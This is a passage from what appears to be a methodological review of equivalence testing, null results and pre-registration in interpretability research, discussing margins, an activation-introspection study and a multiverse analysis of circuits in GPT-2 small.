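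| Correlation within prompts | Effective number of items | Detectable effect | Power with a margin of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 195 | 0.335 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 139 | 0.40 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 108 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 1 | 75 | 0.54 | 33% |

If items with the same prompt were fully dependent, the detectable effect would grow by a factor of √(195/75), or 1.61, to about 0.54 standard deviations. That is well above a margin of 0.4, so a study that seemed sensitive enough would have only a one in three chance of showing equivalence.

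Nadaf repeated the calculation with the prompt as the unit of analysis. The interval then extended beyond the band and the detectable effect exceeded it, so Nadaf describes the result as "a failure to reject with no equivalence bound attached". This description is right. Nadaf had planned to build a defence against malicious fine-tuning only if the test succeeded, so Nadaf did not build it after this inconclusive result.

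The choice of unit also affects positive findings. When Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing certain directions in the weights, the misalignment score fell by 0.541 with items as the unit (p = 0.033). With prompts as the unit, the estimated fall was larger (0.647) but no longer significant (p = 0.052).

### Ways to justify a margin

A margin is circular if it depends on the result being tested. If a researcher sets it at three standard errors of the difference under test and the true difference is zero, the test will pass about 82% of the time, whether the study has a hundred observations or a million, because a noisier study gets a wider margin.

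Carmichael based the margin on measurement noise, but estimated that noise from the choice of layer, so the comparison between linear and nonlinear probes did not determine its own margin. Replacing a model's best layer with either of the next two changes its score by less than 0.015, and the margin is twice that.

However, noise indicates which differences a method can distinguish, not which ones matter. The figure of 0.015 is also generous. Carmichael lists the variation between the top three layers for six models, and the largest is 0.009, for GPT-2. Doubling that would give a margin of 0.018, at which the equivalence test would have failed.

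It is better to base the margin on how many more errors a lower-scoring probe would miss, which Carmichael's other results let us estimate roughly. When the probe flags 20% of tokens, it catches between 11.6% and 14.9% of all errors without help from the confidence monitor, depending on the model. Across the six models tested, a score 0.03 higher is associated with catching about 0.4 percentage points more of the errors. A researcher who considers half a percentage point negligible can therefore accept the margin of 0.03. The estimate is crude because the models differ in other ways, but it does not rely on the comparison between probes. The choice of margin would be circular only if the researcher decided what counts as negligible after seeing that comparison.

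A researcher can also set the margin as a share of a known effect. Nadaf did something similar when testing whether a fixed amount of bad training data does more harm when spread across four subjects than its four parts would do separately. Before the experiment, Nadaf set the threshold at 40% of the effect of training on one subject, which came to 44.1 on a log-probability scale. The extra harm was 12.6, with an interval from 9.3 to 16.0, so it was above zero but far below the threshold. Recalculating the single-subject effect from the final runs would have raised the threshold to 47.3. The conclusion would have been the same, but in a closer case, recalculating the threshold afterwards could change it.

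The known effect may be an overestimate. In the earlier example of publication bias, a true gain of 0.01 appeared in the literature as 0.025. A margin set at half the published gain would be 0.0125, so the true gain would count as negligible.

Finally, a researcher can adopt a conventional margin, such as the 0.2 standard deviations that Fitzgerald applied to economics. A convention that predates the study cannot be circular, but it may not suit the question. A margin expressed in standard deviations also depends on the sample, because the same change in a model's score counts as a smaller effect when the prompts are more varied.

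### What a narrow margin costs

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at ICML 2026, examined whether researchers can measure a model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) from the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. It used margins set in advance. For calibration error, the margin was 0.02 and the largest difference was 0.00006, so equivalence was easy to show.

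A second test in the audit compared three pairs of measurement conditions on 198 difficult science questions. The margin was 0.015 in the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the model's probabilities. All three results were inconclusive, although one interval excluded zero. With 198 questions, the test would have 80% power only if the differences had a standard deviation below about 0.072 across questions.

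Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. None of the 16 eligible claims came with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh also calculated how many questions it would take to test such a claim. The number depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. At a margin of 2 percentage points, GPQA, a very difficult science benchmark, needs 749 questions, while the easier MMLU needs 2,164 because compression changes more of the answers.

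These numbers are too low for the stated power of 80%. Singh's formula uses the constant for a one-sided claim, 6.18, but a two-sided equivalence test needs 8.56. With the published sample sizes, such a test has only about 60% power even if the true difference is zero. The corrected figures for MMLU are about 39% higher:

| Margin | Questions according to Singh | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
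| 3 points | 962 | 1,330 |
| 2 points | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| 1 point | 8,656 | 12,000 |

### Whether margins are arbitrary

Critics can object that researchers can get the conclusion they want by choosing the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), for example, compares language models that use different rules to route each token to specialised parts of the network. Five of the ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

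Researchers who skip equivalence tests and treat every non-significant difference as no difference are still using a margin, of about two standard errors. The sample size and the noise determine that margin, regardless of how large a difference would matter, and researchers usually don't state it. If they state a margin explicitly, readers can criticize it and compare the 90% interval with a margin of their own.

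The data can also show that some margins are unreasonable. In the routing study, two training runs of the same design differed by 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to −0.005. These runs would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 and only just pass with a margin of 0.02.

The researchers also included a different kind of router as a case that should fail the test. Its difference from the best of the other designs had a 90% interval from −0.041 to −0.025. It fails at a margin of 0.03, as intended, but would pass at 0.05, which suggests that 0.05 is too wide. These two checks narrow the reasonable range to roughly 0.02 to 0.03, but half of the pairs fail at 0.02, so half of the conclusions still depend on which end the researcher picks. Choosing a margin within that range requires deciding how much prediction loss would affect the use of these models, preferably before seeing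 the test results.

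## A bounded null on whether models can report changes to their own activations

A researcher can also report the smallest margin at which the data would pass an equivalence test, instead of fixing the margin in advance. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether language models can detect changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered activations inside eight open-weight models and asked each model whether anything had changed. The answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of about 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5. Ferrara concludes that any advantage over guessing is below 0.0015 AUC.

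Few null results in interpretability have such a small bound or such good evidence that the method works. But the bound comes from only two of the models, and both gave nearly the same answer every time.

### How the study worked

Ferrara altered a model's activations while it read each question from a set drawn from 12 standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The interventions included scaling the activations at one layer and setting them to zero. In the main tests, Ferrara intervened only at layer 16, then immediately asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. The model had to reply in a fixed data format.

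Each altered run was matched with a sham run that asked the same question without altering the activations. Without sham runs, a model that always reports a change would seem to detect every intervention. A second control altered the activations in a random direction, at a strength meant to disturb the model's next-word predictions as much as the real intervention did. If a model reports both equally often, it may be detecting a general disturbance rather than the specific change. In a third control, an unaltered copy of the model received only the visible text, to show how much could be guessed from the text alone. This control matters little for a null result, because there is no successful detection to explain.

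The figure of 0.5007 comes from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with interventions of several strengths. A smaller set of 508 pairs covered all eight models. A third set covered three models and extended the interventions to other layers, attention heads and SAE features. Its AUC was 0.5036 over 1,113 pairs.

### The positive control and the linear probe

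As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions and tested it on 100 directions that were not in its training data. The fine-tuned copy reported a change in all 100 altered runs and in none of the 100 sham runs. With only 100 runs of each kind, the true error rate could be up to about 3%, but the prompt, the answer-parsing software and the scoring clearly work.

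This positive control replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction. The main tests used different interventions, so the control does not show that even a trained model could report those. A closer control would train and test a model on the interventions from the main tests. Fine-tuning also cannot show whether an untrained model detects a change but tends not to report it.

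Even a working method would find nothing if the change left no trace for the model to report. Ferrara trained linear probes to tell altered runs from sham runs. At layer 16, the probes were right on 95.8% of 48 held-out examples for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral, and at the deeper layers tested they made no errors. The information was therefore still in the activations shortly before the model answered.

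However, it may not have been in a form the model could use. Ferrara's probes read an average over all positions in the prompt, including the altered ones. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a stricter test, altering one of nine sentences and reading the activations only at the last token, where the model has to answer. Even in a network with random weights, a probe identified the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Altering a network therefore leaves some readable trace even if the network has learned nothing. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

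### Why the estimate is so precise

With yes-or-no answers, the AUC depends on only two rates:

AUC = 0.5 + (H − F)/2

where H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F is the share of sham runs in which it does. An AUC of 0.5007 means that H exceeds F by 0.0014, or about 16 answers out of 11,216.

If every answer were an independent coin flip, the AUC would have a standard error of ½√(0.5/11,216), or 0.33 points. Ferrara's bounds imply a standard error of only about 0.02 points. The estimated advantage is 0.07 points, and the data cannot exclude an advantage of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). That p-value puts the two values 1.4 standard errors apart.

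This could happen if the answers hardly vary or if the two answers in a pair nearly always agree, and both are true here. In the eight-model tests, Qwen never reported a change, while Mistral reported one in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs. The larger set of tests shows the same pattern indirectly. Ferrara also reports d′, the difference between H and F after each is converted to a position on a normal curve, which gives a gap more weight when both rates are close to 0% or 100%. For the AUC and d′ to agree, Qwen must have reported a change about 2% to 3% of the time and Mistral about 95%.

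At those rates, independent answers would still give a standard error of about 0.12 points. The rest of the precision comes from agreement within pairs. When H and F are nearly equal, the standard error is

SE = ½√(q/n)

where n is the number of pairs and q is the share in which the two answers differ. A standard error of 0.02 points means that only about 20 of the 11,216 pairs differed. The models always chose the most likely next word, so both runs in a pair gave the same answer unless the intervention changed it. The study therefore shows very precisely that these interventions almost never changed the answer.

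The estimate is about three standard errors above 0.5, so an ordinary test would show a significant but tiny advantage. Ferrara does not interpret this as detection because one scoring decision has a much larger effect. The main analysis drops a pair if either answer is unreadable. Counting unreadable answers as "no change" moves d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, which is roughly 2 points of AUC below chance and more than ten times the bound, because altered runs produced more unreadable answers than sham runs. The one-sided claim that models do not detect the change holds under either scoring, but the two-sided claim that the AUC is within 0.15 points of chance depends on how unreadable answers are scored.

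### Floor effects

A model that always answers "no" has an AUC of exactly 0.5, whether it detects nothing or detects changes too weakly to make it answer "yes", which is a floor effect. Mistral has a ceiling effect, because it nearly always answers "yes" and detecting a change could raise that rate only slightly.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Introspection* how much a floor effect can hide. They added a concept to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier part of a conversation, then asked the model whether anyone had done so. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without the concept and 0.3% with it. Answers given at those rates would have an AUC of 0.5005, the same as Ferrara's result for Qwen2.5-7B in the larger set of tests.

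The researchers then added a document to the prompt explaining how a model might detect such a change. The probability of "yes" became 0.8% without the concept and 39.9% with it, an AUC of about 0.70. With enough trials of the first prompt, a researcher could have ruled out an advantage of 0.15 points, even though the same model had an advantage of 20 points with the second prompt.

This means that a tight bound for one prompt is weak evidence about what a model can detect. It does not show that Ferrara's models have a hidden ability. Prompts can also lower accuracy, as the same document did for Llama-3.3-70B, which fell from 75% to 38%.

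Near-constant answers cause similar trouble elsewhere. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a new version of a model that grades research proposals gave 93% of them the same score. When the researchers asked the model to list defects, it still found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, and rewording the grading prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. They treat the near-constant scores as a failure of the instrument rather than evidence that the proposals were equally good.

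The distinction matters for Ferrara's broader claim that the models lack the ability, but it hardly matters for a monitor that relies on asking the model this exact question, because a constant answer is useless whatever the cause. A researcher could reduce the floor effect by measuring the probability of "yes" instead of only the final answer, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, or by asking which of several sentences changed, so that "no" is not an option.

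### A bound without a margin

Ferrara reports an exclusion bound instead of setting an equivalence margin. When the estimate is above chance, the bound is

bound = (AUC − 0.5) + z × SE

where z is 1.645 for tests at the 5% level. With an estimate of 0.07 points and a standard error of 0.02, the bound is about 0.11 points. The headline figure of 0.15 uses a much stricter level, p < 0.0001. Ferrara's reason for this approach is that it takes the choice of margin out of the researcher's hands.

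As in the example of two probes, such a bound does not by itself show equivalence, since even very noisy data yield one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats a null result as inconclusive if its bound is larger than the smallest effect that would matter. It applies this rule to one of its own null results, from 33 research proposals, which excluded only effects above 0.427 standard deviations.

Ferrara's headline bound easily passes this test. An AUC of 0.5015 would be useless to a monitor, and a margin below 0.15 points would be hard to defend. Not setting a margin in advance is therefore a minor weakness for the two-model estimate. It matters more for the claim about all eight models, where the data are much less precise.

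### Two models or eight

In the eight-model tests, the pooled d′ is 0.0000, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.043. This looks like a perfect null, but the AUCs of the individual models show that it comes partly from differences cancelling out:

| Model | Pairs | Reports of a change, altered minus sham | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74 | +4 | 0.527 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88 | +2 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 0.500 |
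| GLM-4-9B | 86 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4 | 88 | −2 | 0.489 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | −2 | 0.482 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12 | −2 | 0.417 |

These differences are small enough to be noise. Mistral's advantage almost disappeared in the larger set of tests, where its AUC was 0.5011. But if one model could detect changes and another tended to give the opposite of the correct answer, pooling their results would hide both effects.

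For a claim about open-weight models of this size, the unit of analysis is the model. The six of the eight models with more than 50 pairs have an average AUC of 0.5015, with a 90% interval from about 0.488 to 0.515. The exclusion bound is therefore about 1.5 points, which is ten times the headline figure but still small. This interval treats the six as a random sample of models, which they are not.

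### Reports after random perturbations

Ferrara used the random perturbations to test whether models could distinguish the intended intervention from a disturbance of similar size. Only Qwen2.5-7B had a properly matched control. On a scale that compares next-word predictions, its average disturbance was 0.231 for the random direction and 0.234 for the intervention. For Mistral, the random direction was about 40% more disruptive than the intervention. For the other six models, Ferrara standardised the size of the random change but did not match its effect to that of the intervention.

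The poor matching does not weaken the null result, because no model distinguished the intervention from a sham run. But the random perturbations also test whether models can report a change, and two models did surprisingly well. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38.0% of runs with a random perturbation and in 4 of 88 sham runs (4.5%). Phi-4 reported one in 58.0% of runs with a random perturbation and about 32% of sham runs. These rates give AUCs of about 0.67 for GLM-4-9B and 0.63 for Phi-4.

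So the abstract's statement that no model beat chance when asked about alterations to its computation is true of the intended interventions but not of the random ones. Ferrara interprets the higher rates as a response to disturbance, not to the particular thing that changed. The random perturbations may instead have made the models more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found such a bias in Llama-3.1-8B, and it entirely explained the model's apparent success at yes-or-no detection. Separating these explanations would require asking unrelated yes-or-no questions during the same perturbations.

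Other evidence suggests that reports of a change depend on the kind and strength of the disturbance. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested models by randomly removing activations or adding noise to them. Without a disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models reported removal at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. Three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, did less well.

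### One null among several outcomes

Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" in all 190 readable runs of the eight-model tests, but its average stated confidence was lower in altered runs (0.620) than in sham runs (0.858). Stated confidence distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

Ferrara picked out this result as the largest of eight without correcting for the number of models. The result would survive that correction if the interval is right. But the interval treats all 190 runs as independent, and they used only 24 benchmark questions, with about four altered and four sham runs for each. If the runs for a question were fully dependent, the standard error would double and the interval would just include 0.5. Confirming the result would require a larger sample and a check on whether the same intervention also lowers the model's confidence in its answers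 to unrelated questions.

Two of the other outcomes produced no usable answer. When Ferrara asked which layer had changed, models declined to name one in 967 of 1,184 altered runs. A test of whether models would mention a change without being asked produced no pairs to compare. The study therefore has one well-measured null, for the yes-or-no answer, and a possible positive for confidence. The refusals to name a layer and the missing pairs do not add to the evidence that models cannot introspect.

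### Whether the result conflicts with concept injection

The best-known positive findings come from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. The publicly released Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

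A detection rate of 20% with no false alarms gives an AUC of 0.60, which is 10 points above chance. Ferrara's data exclude an advantage that large for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B under the conditions tested. The bound for the average of six models is looser, at 1.5 points, but still well below 10.

The two results are compatible because the conditions were very different. Lindsey tested much more capable models and searched for the best layer and strength, whereas Ferrara's main tests used a single layer. Lindsey also kept adding the concept while the model generated its reply, but Ferrara altered activations only while the model processed the prompt. Most importantly, Lindsey added a recognisable concept. Claude Opus 4.1 reported random directions much less readily, in only 9 of 100 trials even at a higher strength. Lindsey also stresses that models usually fail to report the change.

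Some open-weight models also show the ability, so the difference is not simply between Claude and open-weight models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the detection result in large open models, which could often tell that something was wrong without reliably naming the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the ability in Gemma3-27B, again without false alarms. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in this model, but not in the larger Qwen3-235B. Ferrara's required data format could have had a similar effect.

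The sharpest contrast is within Llama-3.1-8B, which Ferrara also tested. Like Ferrara, Hahami and colleagues found no real yes-or-no detection in this model, but it could identify which of ten sentences they had altered with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. It could do this only when the changes were to early layers. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the same model named the altered position 44% of the time when it could choose among ten positions or "none". Zou, Sun and colleagues had selected concepts that the models located well in earlier trials, so 44% overstates its accuracy for concepts in general. The model also named a position in 37% of runs where nothing had changed.

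Detection also depends on which layer is changed. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they made the change at its first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made a change of the same relative size at layer 6. Ferrara's main tests used layer 16 and the additional tests started at layer 8, so they may have missed the layers where small models do best.

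These findings conflict with Ferrara's broadest conclusion, that the models cannot tell when their own computation has changed, but not with the data behind it. Ferrara's rules for interpreting the study allow a narrower conclusion, an upper bound on how well a model can report a change for a given intervention, layer and question. The rules explicitly exclude the claim that a model lacks all introspective access.

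## One circuit task analysed 15,840 ways under a pre-registered plan

Findings about circuits, like Ferrara's null result, depend on the researcher's choices, so a component may appear to play a part in a task under one reasonable analysis but not under another. Mahale (August 2026) analysed one task in one small model in 15,840 ways, following a plan fixed in advance, to measure how much these choices matter. The circuits and the written descriptions derived from them varied widely, although differences in circuit size explain much of the headline result.

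### Seven choices in finding a circuit

The task is indirect object identification. Given the text "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Anna". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* as the most widely used task in circuit discovery. The model analysed is GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI.

To find a circuit automatically, a researcher treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the model's components, mainly the attention heads that move information between words, and the edges carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. The researcher uses activation patching, or a faster approximation of it, to estimate how much each edge affects the answer. The edges with the largest effects form the circuit. To test the circuit, the researcher disables all the other edges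 and checks whether the model still prefers the right name.

Mahale pre-registered a grid of seven choices in this procedure, including the evaluation metric, the ablation method and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. Running all the combinations is a multiverse analysis, which *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) defines as processing the data in all plausible ways, or a sample of them, to see how robust a finding is.

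Fixed code then turned each circuit into a structured statement like those a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file the same statement.

### Overlap and flip rate

Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

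overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 8, their overlap is 8/192, or about 4%.

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. Suppose three of five analyses lead to statement A, one to B and one to C. Only three of the ten pairs agree, so the flip rate is 70%, even though most analyses support A.

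Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. The median overlap between circuits was 4%, and the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the analyses. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%.

Circuit size had a larger effect. Size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, was an outcome of the analysis and not one of the seven choices. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That rate is an average over circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which always led to the same statement, and circuits with up to 2,000 edges, where about 45% of same-size pairs led to different statements.

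Differences in size also limit how much circuits can overlap. A circuit with 10 edges cannot overlap by more than 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. Going by the number of circuits of each size, the median overlap across all pairs would be only 5% even if every larger circuit contained every smaller one. The observed median of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the circuits use different parts of the model.

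Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They searched GPT-2 small for circuits that could do the task with every other edge set to zero, and penalised overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of their circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, solved every example but shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The two circuits are almost the same size, so their low overlap means they consist largely of different edges.

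### What the plan fixed

Before the main run, Mahale committed the plan to a public code repository, with a threshold for each hypothesis. Mahale also drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, logged deviations from the plan, and rejected one of the hypotheses. A rule set in advance discarded 52.3% of the analyses, more with some metrics than with others, and Mahale did not repair any of the discarded analyses. When the confidence interval method proved invalid for one set of results, Mahale reported those estimates without usable intervals, because choosing a new method after seeing the results was the kind of flexibility the study examined.

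However, the plan also committed Mahale to a misleading statistic. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random ones, a null control, and pooled circuits of all sizes. In the pooled comparison, the random circuits had the lower flip rate, as if circuit discovery were less consistent than chance. The results by size are very different:

| Edges | Discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
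|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits with 1,000 edges or more always led to the same statement, probably because they spread over the whole network. This consistency lowered the pooled flip rate for random circuits. Weighting each size by its number of discovered pairs gives a flip rate of about 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones, which reverses the pooled comparison. Discovered circuits were still less consistent than random ones between 500 and 2,000 edges, which the weighted average doesn't show.

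Pre-registration prevented Mahale from choosing whichever comparison looked better, but it could not ensure that the planned comparison was a good one. Mahale reports the planned result with the breakdown by size, and warns that the same problem can arise in any multiverse analysis whose options select objects of different sizes.

The 95% interval for the main flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because it reflects only the variation among thousands of analyses. For a claim about circuit discovery in general, the unit of analysis is the model or the task, and Mahale studied one of each. A replication on a second small model, Pythia-160M, had not yet run at publication, but Mahale had already registered the criteria for success and failure.

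### Whether different circuits do different things

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives another explanation for such instability. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text, and varied how common the words were. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three circuits extracted using words of similar frequency. Yet the circuits did about as well on one another's test data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. The researchers conclude that discovery methods return one of a set of interchangeable circuits, so a different circuit need not mean a different mechanism.

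They found that circuits from rare and common words do not differ in function, and took two steps to make this null result informative. As a positive control, they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. They also calculated the smallest advantage on a circuit's own word group that their transfer test had 80% power to detect, which was between 0.013 and 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

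Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Pairs of circuits in the grid agreed on 60.3% of examples, but given how often each circuit was right, they would have agreed on about 59.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

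This reply is less convincing for the smallest circuits, whose accuracy was about 51%. That is close to guessing between two names, so their answers would be mostly noise whatever mechanism they belonged to. But raw agreement is also weak evidence for the rival reading. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, while circuits with similar accuracies would agree on roughly 77% to 91% by chance. The transfer tests provide better evidence, as does an experiment that swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words. In the same four models, the answer followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time.

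The two studies may both be right, because they sampled different kinds of circuit. In the copying study, every circuit from the four larger models recovered at least 80% of its model's accuracy, whereas Mahale's grid includes many circuits that barely do the task. Circuits that work well may be interchangeable, even though published settings also produce many that do not work. Repeating the grid with a minimum circuit accuracy, set in advance, would help test this.

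Short et al. advise researchers to check whether the options in a grid are defensible and equivalent, and appearing in published code does not guarantee either. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI agents proposed alternative analyses for published papers, and a co-author with medical expertise examined ten that appeared to change the findings substantially. Nine did not establish an important change under a defensible alternative, and the tenth remained unresolved. Ten cases from another field cannot show how many of Mahale's options are unsuitable, but they suggest that a raw flip rate can exaggerate how much careful analysts would disagree.

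### How stable a circuit should be

Even with every setting fixed, a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. A bootstrap estimates how much the circuit varies by drawing new datasets at random from the original, with replacement, and repeating the analysis on each. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* did this 100 times for each combination of three models and three tasks. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. The paper recommends that researchers report the average overlap from at least 100 resamples, along with the variation in the circuits' error rates. It tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

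Better methods could remove some of the instability. When the researchers calculated each edge's effect exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, but with a common fast approximation it often exceeded the mean. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a discovery method whose circuits change less when researchers resample the data. It also finds that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits, and a larger sample of prompts would not remove that variation.

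A fixed minimum such as 0.8 can mislead, because large circuits overlap a lot by chance. *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the overlap between circuits found with different random seeds, and between random circuits of the same size. For attention heads in Gemma-3-4B, on questions about diagrams, the overlap was 0.83, against 0.77 for the random circuits. In Qwen3-VL-2B, on questions about which objects are in a picture, it was 0.69 against 0.27. Only the Gemma result passes the 0.8 minimum, although the Qwen result is much further above chance.

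### Null claims about components

If a component is missing from a circuit, researchers may conclude that it does not matter. Of the 1,289 edges in the second circuit that Chen and colleagues found, 1,193 are missing from the first, so a researcher who had found only the first might dismiss nearly all of the second. Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge circuit for the task. When they excluded any one of its edges and searched again, they still found circuits that did the task well.

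The discovery method in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. This threshold resembles an equivalence margin, but the researchers chose it to balance the circuit's size against its fidelity to the full model, not by deciding how large an effect would matter. Edges whose individual effects fall below it can still be important together. In the largest Pythia model, adding the edges selected for only one word group to the edges common to all groups raised accuracy by 0.76 on that group and 0.73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. The circuits for the other groups had left out these useful edges, apparently because different edges could serve the same function.

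A null claim about a component is more credible if the component's effect is negligible under every defensible analysis. A researcher could list those analyses in advance, run an equivalence test under each and claim a general null only if all of them pass. They wouldn't need to correct for multiple tests, because every test has to pass, as with the two one-sided tests that make up an equivalence test.

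Requiring every test to pass lowers power. If seven independent tests each have 90% power, they will all pass only 48% of the time. Tests on the same data usually pass or fail together more often than independent ones, so the loss would normally be smaller. If only some of the tests pass, the researcher can still claim a null for those analyses and name the ones that failed.

### A prediction that failed in reverse

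In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) pre-registered the prediction that certain planes in Gemma 2 2B's activation space would have more holonomy than others. Holonomy measures how much a space twists. Richards expected more of it in planes defined by two SAE features active on a given text than in control planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. To measure it, Richards carried a pair of reference directions around a small loop in each plane and recorded how far they had rotated on their return, relative to the loop's area.

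The plan set 25% as the smallest increase that would matter and allowed four verdicts. A prediction is corroborated if the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold, falsified if it lies below, and inconclusive if it includes the threshold. If the data do not permit the comparison, the verdict is undefined.

Across 390 texts, planes with two active features had about a quarter less holonomy than the controls (95% interval from 14% to 36% less). This falsified the prediction, but through an effect in the opposite direction rather than a null result. A second prediction, that holonomy would rise with the size of the activation's component within the plane, was also falsified. The estimate was 9% lower, with an interval from 20% lower to 4% higher. This is an informative null because the interval excludes an increase of 25%. Both predictions received the same verdict, so readers need the intervals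 to distinguish the two outcomes. A third prediction, about the order of three types of plane, was undefined because random planes overlapped too little in size with the others.

Richards chose the sample size to give 90% power to distinguish a 25% effect from zero. By symmetry, the same sample would have about a 90% chance of ruling out a 25% increase if the true effect were zero, so the design was well suited to producing an informative null result. It was much less suited to corroboration, because if the true increase were exactly 25%, the whole interval would lie above the 25% threshold only about 2.5% of the time.

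Richards revised the plan once before collecting the main data, after noticing that the estimate of variability came from the wrong point in the model. The correction used only texts reserved for pilot work. In a later check outside the plan, differences in how much the loop distorted the reference directions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two types of plane. The reversal may therefore be partly due to distortion rather than rotation alone.

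### What a code repository cannot provide

Mahale and Richards both registered their plans in code repositories, a practice that has spread in 2026 and, at its best, leaves a detailed public record. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and includes the original plan for readers to check. For *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the researchers wrote software that kept the sealed test data for two of the studies locked unless the plan was committed and unmodified. They also disclose that they amended another plan seven minutes after committing it, after two brief trial runs but before any evaluation.

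The trail is less useful if outsiders cannot inspect it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact time its plan was frozen and a digital fingerprint of the file, but the repository is not public. Even in a public repository, a commit date is weak evidence because the commit's author can set it. In Dark Reading's *How Attackers Could Dupe Developers Into Downloading Malicious Code From GitHub*, the security firm Checkmarx explains how someone can fake years of activity by backdating commits. A researcher could backdate a plan in the same way. Depositing the plan with an independent archive before the study begins would give a more reliable date.

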